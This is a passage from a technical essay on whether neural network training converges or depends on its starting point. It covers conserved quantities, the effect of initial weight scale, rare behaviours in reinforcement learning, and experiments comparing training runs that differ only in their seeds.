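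He offers two pieces of evidence that training leaves little room for variation. One is that researchers can stitch separately trained networks together by feeding the early part of one into the later part of another, and the combination works without further training. The method describes each input by how similar the network's internal activity for it is to the activity for a fixed set of reference inputs, so two networks whose activity patterns are rotated copies of each other give identical descriptions. Successful stitching therefore shows that the networks arranged their inputs in a similar way. But it has worked for networks with similar architectures and data, so it doesn't show how alike two very different learners would be.

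Pope's other evidence is an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights that researchers trained through only 40 numbers. If w₀ is the list of initial weights and each v is a fixed direction in which all the weights can move together, the network's weights are always

w = w₀ + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θ₄₀v₄₀

and training adjusts only the 40 values of θ. Every network that this procedure can produce lies in a space of at most 40 dimensions. Pope notes that ordinary training is much less restricted, but he still expects its results to have an intrinsic dimension far below the number of weights.

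The formula includes a starting point, w₀. Forty well-chosen directions are enough to get from there to a good classifier. A different start gives a different 40-dimensional slice of weight space, and these slices may not intersect. Each start could therefore have its own low-dimensional set of reachable weights, so the result is compatible with either view of how much the starting point matters.

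A commenter raised another objection by supposing that the space of powerful minds does have 40 dimensions, and that humans vary along 3 of them but are all the same on the other 37. This is essentially Yudkowsky's earlier picture of people as cars of one make and model in different colours, because if each dimension had just two settings, humans would account for 8 of about 1.1 trillion combinations.

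Pope replied that training data determine most of what a mind is like, while architecture and training method contribute comparatively little information. Training on human data could therefore make a system similar to humans in the ways that matter for values and behaviour, even if it lacked many quirks of the brain. He acknowledged that the data language models train on still differ greatly from what human brains learn from.

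This is a better argument than the one about thinness, because it gives a reason to expect AI systems in a particular part of the space. It also makes convergence depend on training data, which are among the starting conditions. If Pope is right, two systems trained on human writing end up close together partly because they started with the same material. A system that learned entirely by trial and error in a chemical plant might end up somewhere else. Pope's view is therefore partly a case that starting conditions matter, with data as the important one. Shared data, rather than capability, could also explain any likeness among today's AI systems.

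### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This holds for any architecture and doesn't require agents to share training data or learn in similar ways.

The theorem is about a simplified world with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. P is the fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and makes choices without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that its chance of achieving each such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

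Anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.08 for an agent that succeeds 80% as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.2) on goals of up to 101 sub-goals. It is at most 0.07 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), but on goals of up to 1,001 sub-goals. So even a very unreliable agent must know a lot about its world if it can pursue long enough goals.

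In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7. The agent's goal involves pushing the door ten times, and its first move commits it to either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings". The best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. If a perfect agent switches at that point, the probability must be between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect agent sometimes bets wrongly, which is why δ appears in the formula.

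The theorem applies only to agents with goals that take several steps. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite about the probabilities can be inferred from even perfect performance on one-step goals.

They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

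This strongly supports convergence in what capable agents know about a shared environment, but not in how they are built. Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a world model if its choices are enough to work one out. The agent may have no separate part that makes predictions and may never use predictions to plan. An agent that runs an explicit simulator and one that looks up its responses in a gigantic table would both satisfy the theorem. AI researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it covers learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system, which may represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail.

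The theorem doesn't limit goals either. Its agent can pursue any goal someone gives it, so the theorem doesn't show what an agent with its own goals would choose.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their surroundings, and do well on average rather than on every goal. Such agents need memory. If two situations look the same now but call for opposite bets because their histories differ, an agent whose memory treats them as the same must get at least one bet wrong. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction the tests don't require, their memories must be the same except for their labels.

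Agreement up to relabelling is weak, because relabelling can move internal states that were close together far apart. The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi establish a stronger agreement for common types of network, where a linear conversion is enough, though they also require minimality. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test, so two capable agents with different tasks can know different things about the same world.

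All these theorems take the list of states as given, but a mind in the real world has to work out what to keep track of. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself makes some summaries far more useful than others, so many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same ones. For example, the temperature and pressure of the gas in a balloon affect things across the room, but the exact position of each molecule makes almost no difference to them. Any mind that needs to predict the balloon from a distance therefore has reason to keep track of those few quantities and ignore the rest. It is unclear how far minds would converge in this way, because which summaries are useful also depends on what a mind can sense and what it is trying to do. A related proposal, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that networks trained on different tasks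 come to represent the same underlying reality in similar ways.

### The extreme version

*The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, a blog essay, considers nearly the strongest possible form of convergence. It asks whether Sloman's space of possible minds might reduce to a single point, at least as far as intelligence is concerned. On this hypothesis, any system with enough computing power will inevitably develop the traits we associate with intelligence, whatever its origin or physical structure.

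The essay gives three reasons: simple AI methods with more computing power keep beating elaborate ones with less, crows and octopuses behave in ways people can understand, and ChatGPT doesn't seem exotic. The author argues that if there were a great many different ways to be intelligent, evolution and engineering would be unlikely to keep producing the same one. The author calls the idea a very rough sketch and concedes that ChatGPT would seem familiar anyway because it learned from human text and reactions.

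Cannell's estimates include a counterexample to the hypothesis. The computers behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum used to compete at a guessing puzzle, and he puts their total at 5 × 10^28 operations, about 5,000 times his figure for a human brain. They learned nothing, because the process didn't change the system in response to its results. A weaker version of the hypothesis, which requires a learning process and a varied world as well as computing power, avoids this objection. But on that version, what the system learns from and what it is rewarded for could again affect the kind of mind that results.

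## How a starting point limits a learning process, and how the limit is lost

The arguments for path dependence and for convergence both depend on how much a learning process retains of its starting point. One can calculate this by hand in very small networks. A starting point can limit what follows in at least four ways: units that start identical may stay identical, training may leave some quantities unchanged, the initial weights may be large or small, and a system may never try some behaviour. Identical units, initial weight size and untried behaviour can all change what the trained system does. The conserved quantities change only its weights, if the data determine what the network computes. For each of these limits, some change to the training process can remove it.

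These examples are far simpler than a language model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to solve exactly and gives intuition about larger systems.

### Identical units stay identical

The XOR task is to answer 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A common kind of hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units can compute XOR:

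ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) or (0, 1), and 2 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1).

Suppose instead that both units start with the same weights. Each has incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.5, no constant, and an outgoing weight of 0.5. For the input (1, 0), each unit's activity is 0.5 and the network's output is 0.5, but the correct answer is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope is −0.25 for each of the two outgoing weights and the two weights from x₁. A step of size 0.1 raises all four to 0.525. The units are still identical, so every later step also changes them in the same way.

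The network therefore acts as if it had a single unit with a doubled outgoing weight, and a single unit can't compute XOR. Let s be the unit's weighted sum before ReLU. Whatever the weights, s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0). As s rises, the network's output either never falls or never rises. For the network to answer 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 for the others, s(0, 1) and s(1, 0) would both have to be greater than s(0, 0) and s(1, 1), or both less. The two sides of the equation would then differ, which is impossible. Such a network can get at most three of the four answers right, for example by answering 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for everything else.

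This starting point makes a solution impossible to reach. Longer training, more data or a different data order won't help, because both units always receive the same information. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, also treats them alike. Separating them requires something that acts differently on each, such as random initial weights or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

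A tiny difference between two units' starting weights can be enough for a network to learn a task, but it has to make the units respond to different inputs. Take the network ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), which should output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. If the weights start at 0.001 and −0.001, they grow to 1 and −1, and the network gets both answers right. If they start at 0.001 and 0.002, the weights still differ, but both units respond only to x = 1. Training increases both weights equally until they add up to 1, and the network still outputs 0 for x = −1, however long it is trained.

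Training can also get stuck if the weights start at exactly zero. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit and no ReLU, f(x) = abx, should learn ab = 1. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither ever changes. If both start at 0.001, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 brings them above 0.9 within 80 steps.

Random initial weights have essentially no chance of being exactly equal or exactly zero, so ordinary training avoids these traps.

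### What training conserves

The network f(x) = abx also shows how a start can leave a permanent trace without affecting the answers. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with the correct answer 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a

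The rate of change of a² is 2a · da/dt = 2(1 − ab)ab, and b² changes at the same rate, so a² − b² never changes.

A start at (2, 0) has a² − b² = 4 and ends near (2.06, 0.49). A start at (1, 0) has a² − b² = 1 and ends near (1.27, 0.79). The product ab is 1 at both endpoints, so the two networks give the same output for every input, but gradient flow can't take either network to the other's weights.

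The difference could still affect later learning. If the correct value of ab changes, the error initially shrinks at a rate of a² + b², which is 4.47 for the first network and 2.24 for the second. The first would therefore begin to adapt about twice as fast.

Larger networks have many such conserved quantities. In a two-layer ReLU network, there is one for each hidden unit: the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. For a deep linear network, which has several layers and no ReLU, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives a whole matrix of them for each pair of neighbouring layers:

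W_i W_iᵀ − W_{i+1}ᵀ W_{i+1} = constant

Here W_i contains the weights of layer i, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) reports similar laws for parts of modern architectures. An attention layer, which lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, has weight matrices Q, K, V and O. Gradient flow keeps QQᵀ − KKᵀ and VVᵀ − OOᵀ constant. The analysis leaves out the normalisation layers that real transformers contain.

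A list of conserved quantities is complete if every other conserved quantity can be calculated from those on the list. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) proves completeness for a broad class of ReLU networks. Marcotte and colleagues left the question open for attention layers with several parallel parts, called heads. Nguyen and Montúfar report a complete list for these layers in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026).

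Conserved quantities are related to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. For example, doubling a and halving b doesn't change ab. But not every symmetry comes with a conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example of a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities.

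Rotation of the hidden layer is the symmetry with no matching conserved quantity. Such a quantity would need a gradient that always pointed along the rotation. It would then rise all the way round the circle, but it would also have to be back at its original value after a full turn, which is impossible. So even gradient flow doesn't have a conserved quantity for every change to the weights that leaves the function the same.

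### How training forgets conserved quantities

Weight decay of strength λ adds −λa to the rate of change of a and −λb to that of b. The difference a² − b² then shrinks to e^(−2λt) times its original value after time t. If λ = 0.01, a difference of 4 falls to 0.04 in about 230 units of time. Runs that start at (2, 0) and (1, 0) both end near (0.995, 0.995). The fit is slightly worse than without weight decay, because ab is 0.99 instead of 1.

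Marcotte and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so weight decay removes the traces of the starting point in larger networks too. How much of them a real run removes depends on the strength of the decay, the step size and the number of steps. With a decay strength of 0.1 and a step size of 0.0003, about 55% of the original difference remains after 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25% after 100,000. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) notes that training in practice often includes weight decay but omits it from its own analysis. Its exact laws therefore describe a process that preserves more of its starting point than much real training does.

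Steps of finite size also weaken the laws. In the two-weight example, a step of size η multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

From (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step reduces the difference from 4 to 3.96. Later steps reduce it by less and less as the error disappears, and it settles near 3.94. Finite steps alone therefore erase very little of the difference here.

Marcotte and colleagues prove that the average drift in a conserved quantity is at most proportional to the number of steps times the square of the step size, if the slopes stay bounded. They tested this by training ResNet-18, an image classifier, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.005 and ten seeds for each. The drift grew with the square of the step size, as predicted. But those runs lasted only 50 steps, and drift can build up over a long run.

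Noise in the training data has a larger effect, because it keeps the error from disappearing. Suppose the correct answer is 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, redrawn at each step. Even when ab = 1, a typical step has an error of about 0.5. If the noisy error replaces ab − 1 in the same formula and η = 0.1, the difference shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average. A difference of 4 typically falls below 0.04 in under 2,000 steps, whereas without noise it would have stayed near 3.94.

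Very large steps erase part of the difference for another reason. Near ab = 1, each step multiplies a small error by about 1 − η(a² + b²). If η(a² + b²) is more than 2, the error grows and training can't settle there. The end point (2.06, 0.49) is therefore stable only for step sizes below about 0.45, and (1.27, 0.79) only below about 0.89.

*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies this example with step sizes between 0.90 and 0.96. The weights oscillate, which shrinks the difference between a² and b² until training becomes stable, usually before the difference reaches zero. For a step size of 0.9, the remaining difference is at most 0.97. In each of three simulated runs, the final difference matched the upper limit for its step size, so it was determined by the step size rather than the exact starting point.

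How much a learning process preserves about its starting point depends on the learning rule as well as the architecture. Language models usually train with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which all weights move at the same speed and the slope determines only their direction. In numerical tests on two-layer linear networks, they found a conserved quantity only when each layer had one weight. In that case, |a| − |b| stays constant, so training from (2, 0) leads to about (2.41, 0.41) instead of (2.06, 0.49).

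### Large and small initial weights

Conserved quantities can also affect a network's answers if the training data don't fully determine its function. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly how this happens in a simple model. With two inputs, its output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights:

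β₁ = u₁² − v₁² and β₂ = u₂² − v₂²

All four weights start at the same value α, so the output is zero at first. (Using two weights per coefficient avoids the trap at zero described earlier.)

Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1), with the correct answer 2. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit it perfectly. Gradient flow keeps u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ equal to α², and the solution it reaches depends on α:

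| Initial weight α | β₁ | β₂, which is also the answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

All four networks answer 2 for the training example. For the new input (0, 1), their answers range from 0.4 to almost zero.

This happens because weights in this model grow by multiplication. The first input is twice as large as the second, so the logarithm of u₁ grows twice as fast as u₂'s. If both weights start at α = 0.01, by the time u₁ has grown a hundredfold to 1, u₂ has grown only tenfold to 0.1. Squaring these gives coefficients of about 1 and 0.01. If the weights start at α = 10, tiny percentage changes are enough to fit the example, and multiplying by slightly different factors is nearly the same as adding amounts in the ratio 2 to 1. This gives coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4.

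Woodworth and colleagues prove that, whenever gradient flow fits the data, it finds the fitting solution that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σ q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

When the initial scale α is large, this amounts to minimising the sum of the squared coefficients. When α is small, it approaches minimising the sum of their absolute values, which favours solutions with many zero coefficients. The initial scale therefore acts as an inductive bias.

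The size of a network's starting weights can make a large difference to how well it generalises. Suppose the right answer depends on only r of d inputs. With random data, a network that starts with very small weights needs a number of examples roughly proportional to r · log d, while one that starts with large weights needs a number proportional to d. Given too few examples, the network with large starting weights can fit all its training data and still do badly on new data. Woodworth and colleagues also report qualitatively similar effects in deep ReLU networks, for which no such exact formula is available.

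In this model, other features of the starting point matter less when the initial weights are small, so networks tend to produce similar outputs even if the relative sizes of those weights differ. Suppose the weights for the second input begin twice as large as those for the first. When all the weights are large, gradient flow now ends near β = (0.5, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.4), so the output for (0, 1) rises from 0.4 to 1. When the weights are very small, gradient flow still approaches (1, 0). With α = 0.01 for the first input and 0.02 for the second, it ends near (0.98, 0.04).

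Getting close to that limit can require extremely small weights. Woodworth and colleagues' general guarantee requires an exponentially small α, although this two-input example gets close at much larger values of α. They suggest that the need for such small weights may explain why researchers have had trouble demonstrating the limit in experiments.

More data can remove the effect of scale. If the training set also includes (0, 1) with the answer 0, only β = (1, 0) fits both examples, and training reaches it from every α in the table. Weight decay removes the effect without new data. It shrinks the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ at rate 2λ, which has the same effect as gradually lowering α. If α starts at 1 and λ = 0.01, the answer to (0, 1) falls from about 0.39 to about 0.01 in 460 units of time, while the network keeps fitting its training example almost perfectly. Training can therefore change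 the network's behaviour long after the training error has stopped improving.

### Behaviour that a system never tries

So far the training data have been the same whatever the starting weights. In reinforcement learning, the system's own behaviour produces much of its data. Training makes a behaviour more likely if it earns a reward, but it can't directly reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

If a behaviour has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 100,000 attempts, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is almost certain to appear, while one with a probability of 1 in a million has only about a 10% chance. Two systems that act almost identically at the start can therefore learn different things if only one of them happens to try a rare behaviour.

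Training on other rewards can make the rare behaviour even rarer. Suppose a system chooses option A half the time, option C once in a million attempts, and option B the rest of the time. A earns a small reward, B earns nothing, and C earns the largest reward. A common method gives each option a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and adjusts the scores after each reward. By the time this method has raised the probability of A to 99%, the probability of C has fallen to about 1 in 5 million, which leaves only about a 2% chance that C appears in the next 100,000 attempts.

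A single success may not be enough either. If one reward doubles the probability of C from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, the system will need another 500,000 attempts on average before it tries C again.

Several changes can remove the limit:

- **More attempts.** About 3 million give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour whose probability stays at 1 in a million.
- **Random choices.** If a system picks at random among 1,000 options 1% of the time, it tries each option at least once in 100,000 attempts on average. The chance of seeing a given option within 100,000 attempts is then at least 63%. This helps much less with long plans, since a plan that needs two such choices in a row may have a probability of only 1 in 10 billion.
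- **Rewards for partial success.** Suppose the behaviour has two steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first step appears about 100 times in 100,000 attempts. If training rewards it until it becomes nearly certain, the full behaviour then appears about once in every 1,000 attempts.
- **Demonstrations.** Training a system to imitate examples of the behaviour can make it common enough for rewards to take over.

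Language models learn first from human text. These demonstrations affect which behaviours the models try at all, and so which ones later rewards can strengthen.

A starting point that gives a behaviour a probability of 1 in a million makes it unlikely but still reachable. A behaviour is unreachable if its probability is zero and stays there, for example because the system has no way to perform the necessary action. A developer with a fixed budget may not be able to tell an unlikely behaviour from an unreachable one.

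### A proof that noise can produce the same representation

In the two-weight example, noise made a and b nearly equal whichever starting point was used. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, by Ziyin and Chuang (2025), proves a much more general result for deep linear networks, which they present as an idealised case of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

The setup has two networks, A and B, which may differ in width, depth and initial weights. Each has trainable layers between fixed layers, and the fixed layers may also differ between the networks. The inputs can differ too, but each network's inputs must be an invertible linear transformation of the same underlying data, so neither has information the other lacks. The correct answers are the same for both networks and consist of a linear function of the data plus random noise that doesn't depend on the input. Each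 network must also be wide enough to represent that linear function.

Under these conditions, any hidden layer of A represents the data in the same way as any hidden layer of B, apart from rotation and overall scale. If x and x′ are any two data points, and h_A and h_B are the networks' activity for them, then

h_B(x) · h_B(x′) = c · h_A(x) · h_A(x′)

where c is a constant. The dot products record the lengths of the activity patterns and the angles between them.

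The first step of the proof shows why perfect solutions don't automatically share a representation. One can multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix and have the next layer undo the change. This leaves the network's final output the same but usually changes its hidden representation. Nearly all perfect solutions therefore differ from one another in their hidden representations, much as Braun and colleagues found for two-layer networks.

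The second step is to ask which perfect solution noisy training prefers. Ziyin and Chuang use an established approximation, in which gradient descent on small random batches of data minimises

average loss + η × average squared size of the slope

When η is very small, this means finding the perfect solution with the smallest typical slopes. In the two-weight example, the average squared slope at ab = 1 is proportional to a² + b². The sum is 4.47 at (2.06, 0.49) and 2.24 at (1.27, 0.79), and its minimum is 2, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

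The third step extends this to whole layers. Stretching one layer by e^s and shrinking the next to compensate changes the relevant part of the squared slope to Pe^(−2s) + Re^(2s), where P and R are positive constants. This has a single minimum, so the noise drives the layers toward one particular amount of stretching. The same holds for more complicated combinations of hidden units. In a perfect solution, the only remaining error is the noise in the answers. Because this noise is independent of the input, the equations for the hidden representation depend on the networks' fixed layers and input transformations only through the overall scale, and only a rotation remains undetermined.

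For example, suppose networks A and B each have one hidden layer. A receives (x₁, x₂) and B receives (4x₁, x₂), and both must return (x₁, x₂). The data and noise are equally spread in both directions. Under noisy training, both hidden layers represent the data as a multiple of (x₁, x₂), possibly rotated, because B's first layer undoes the fourfold stretch.

Weight decay without this noise gives a different result. A's hidden layer then represents the data as (x₁, x₂), but B's represents them as (2x₁, x₂), because B's weights are smallest when its two layers share the correction equally. No rotation or overall scaling can make these representations the same. Weight decay can therefore lead networks with different initial weights to matching representations when they receive the same data, but their representations might still differ if they receive different versions of it.

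Weight decay is one of six ways Ziyin and Chuang list for the agreement to fail. The others are:

- **Gradient flow.** Infinitely small steps without noise preserve the conserved quantities, so networks with different starts keep different representations.
- **Different forms of the answers.** Transforming the inputs doesn't affect the result, but transforming the correct answers does. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has yet tested this prediction experimentally.
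- **Incomplete training.** A network may stop at a solution that isn't the best available.
- **Different information.** Each network's data may contain features that are missing from the other's.
- **Instability.** The shared solution may be so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training with the chosen step size can't settle there.

They add in a footnote that the proof also fails if the remaining error depends on the input. This is a serious restriction, because a network that is too simple for its task usually makes larger errors on some inputs than on others.

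The proof is also about the best solutions to an approximate objective. It doesn't show that training reaches them from every starting point, or how long that would take. Ziyin and Chuang suggest that a separate argument about the training process might establish this.

Agreement is also easier in linear networks than in most practical systems. In the shared solution, the middle layers only rotate the data and do little useful computation, so layers at different depths can match. The layers of a language model do different work, so one can't expect them all to have the same representation.

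Even so, the proof identifies a cause of convergence that doesn't require highly capable networks or a hard task. All the perfect solutions compute the same function, and noise favours one representation among them. The conclusion applies only to representation, since the two networks already behave alike, having learned the same function from the same correct answers.

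## Whether repeated training runs end in the same network

Nobody can work out by hand which network a practical training run will produce, so researchers train the same design several times and compare the results. The trained networks usually reach similar accuracy, but their weights differ, and the networks sometimes behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

### Changing a single weight

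In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues tested how small a difference can change the outcome of training. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks to the end on the same images in the same order, so any difference between them came from that one change. The main network was ResNet-20, a small classifier trained to sort little photographs into ten classes.

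At the very start of training, a change of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights, or a change to a single weight, was enough to send the copy to a different minimum. The same changes did much less once 0.5% of the training had passed, and halfway through only very large changes, about 10% of the initial scale, made a measurable difference.

To decide whether two networks are in different minima, the researchers measured the loss barrier between them. If θ and θ′ are the two lists of final weights, one can blend them in any proportion α. The barrier is the largest value, over all proportions, of

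L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αL(θ) + (1 − α)L(θ′)]

The barrier is how far the loss of a blend rises above the level expected from the two networks' own losses. In the earlier example with loss (w² − 1)², the minima are at 1 and −1, where the loss is 0. Halfway between them, at w = 0, the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1.

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function. Swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network from the previous section, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change its answers. But the network halfway between the original and the swapped version computes −ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), which is wrong by 1.5 on three of the four inputs. Permutation alignment corrects for this by reordering one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Researchers then measure the barrier again.

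In these experiments alignment didn't lower the barriers at all. A better alignment method might, but Kwok and colleagues doubt it, since the same method does lower barriers somewhat between networks that started from unrelated random weights. They also averaged the outputs of the original and the altered network. The more the two differed in their representations, the more accurate the average was. Averaging two identical functions would have gained nothing, so the networks had learned different ones. (A larger image model that they fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a new task, did not show this pattern.)

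The barrier is only the rise in loss along the straight line between two networks. Other research suggests that curved paths of low loss connect most minima, perhaps all of them, so a high barrier doesn't show that training could never get from one to the other.

Wider and shallower networks, larger batches of data and a gentler start to training all made runs less sensitive, though no combination the researchers tried removed the sensitivity entirely. Weight decay made runs more sensitive, which is a little surprising because it also erases conserved quantities. A training method can apparently remove one trace of the start while making the choice of minimum more sensitive.

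Networks that have already had long pretraining are much harder to disturb. Longer pretraining made later training more stable for image classifiers, but not always for language models. On two of five language tasks, the version of BERT with the longest pretraining had the highest barriers.

These results support path dependence, but in a form that is of little use to a developer, because the experiments don't show which starting weight to change to get a preferred network. The networks also performed about equally well, so the fact that they sit in different minima doesn't show whether it matters which one training found.

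### Reversing the order of training

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether early differences survive a long period of identical training, using pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair began with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

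Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched in behaviour once both had at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached this within 10,000 updates. At that point, the two networks in a pair still gave different answers on about 3.1% of images on average, and the average representation score was 0.139.

The score comes from a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares two networks' activity on the same inputs. CKA is 1 if one network's activity is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Mutlu averaged it over two layers and subtracted the result from 1:

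H = 1 − (CKA of the second convolutional layer + CKA of the hidden fully connected layer) / 2

If a layer has two units that vary equally and independently, and the other network's layer is the same except that one unit varies twice as strongly, the CKA between them is 5/√34, or about 0.86. This difference alone therefore gives a score (1 − CKA) of about 0.14.

The difference did not fade with more training. In five pairs that Mutlu trained together for 50,000 updates, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, though with so few pairs the rise could be due to chance. The result also held when the two early tasks used the same ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other. Replacing ReLU with a version that lets a small signal through for negative inputs lowered the final score from 0.155 to 0.115, perhaps because units that have stopped activating can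 then start learning again.

The experiment lacks a comparison with networks that differ only in their seeds. If two such networks, trained on all ten digits from the beginning, also scored 0.14 and disagreed on 3% of images, then reversing the tasks would have had no more effect than any other early change. Kwok and colleagues show how small such a change can be. Another useful control would keep the order of the tasks and change one weight.

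One of Mutlu's results suggests that the order itself had an effect. The score measures how far apart two networks are but not in which direction. Mutlu also froze the networks and trained a new output layer on each one's internal activity. With 50 examples per digit, the networks that had started with 0 to 4 did better by an average of 0.58 percentage points. Chance alone would not produce a consistent advantage for one order, but the gap was small and nearly disappeared with 500 examples per digit.

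The disagreement figures also need checking. Two networks can disagree only on an image that at least one of them gets wrong. After 10,000 updates, their average error rates added up to 2.9% and they disagreed on 2.7% of images. If both figures come from the same images, the networks shared errors on fewer than 0.2% of them. One would expect more overlap, since some scrawled digits are hard for any reader.

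This preprint has a single author and studies a very small network. Its runs did not use weight decay, a technique that can remove traces of how a run started. The preprint shows that a difference can last through a long period of shared training, but not that differences usually last in large models.

### Language models from different seeds

The runs in *PolyPythias* look alike by most overall measures. Within each model size, accuracy is similar across the ten seeds, and grammatical information is about equally easy to extract from the models' internal activity. Only two of the fifty runs stand out, both at the largest size (410 million weights). Their loss jumped during training and their accuracy dropped.

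Training runs with similar accuracy still disagree on many individual questions. The study measures agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Runs with different seeds have a κ of about 0.5 at the end of training. For a question with four equally popular answers, this means two runs pick the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in how closely runs of these models agree on next-token probabilities. Between about steps 16 and 256, the runs become more alike as they all learn how common each token is. They diverge sharply until about step 2,000, when they start to use context, and then slowly converge again. Larger models converge more in this last phase, and the smallest hardly at all. Predictions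 of rare tokens end up further apart than before training.

Every run gets better at predicting text during this time, but models can improve and still move apart. For example, suppose that only two of four words can come next, and that both are equally likely. Two untrained models give each of the four words a 25% chance. Later, one model gives the two possible words 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 30% and 70%. Both predict better than before, but they no longer agree.

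### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Average scores can also hide a split between runs that learn something and runs that don't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds per model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, one good and one poor. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger, but someone who trained only one model per size could easily have seen a sudden jump in ability.

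Another experiment by the same researchers is more relevant to path dependence because its unsuccessful runs had learned a different rule. The researchers trained networks to turn English statements into questions. The correct question for "The birds that can sing have eaten" moves the main auxiliary verb to the front: "Have the birds that can sing eaten?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the birds that sing have eaten?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, so the researchers had to test each network on new sentences to find out which rule it had learned.

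Most six-layer networks got all the new sentences right, but some got none right because they consistently applied the cruder rule. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Adding layers therefore made networks more systematic and increased the differences between seeds. Including more sentences with nested structure in the rest of the training text made networks more likely to learn the correct rule, but even when all the other sentences had nested structure, networks trained from some seeds still learned the wrong one.

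This is high path dependence in Hubinger's sense. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2019 study by McCoy, Min and Linzen that had already reported such variation among copies of BERT.

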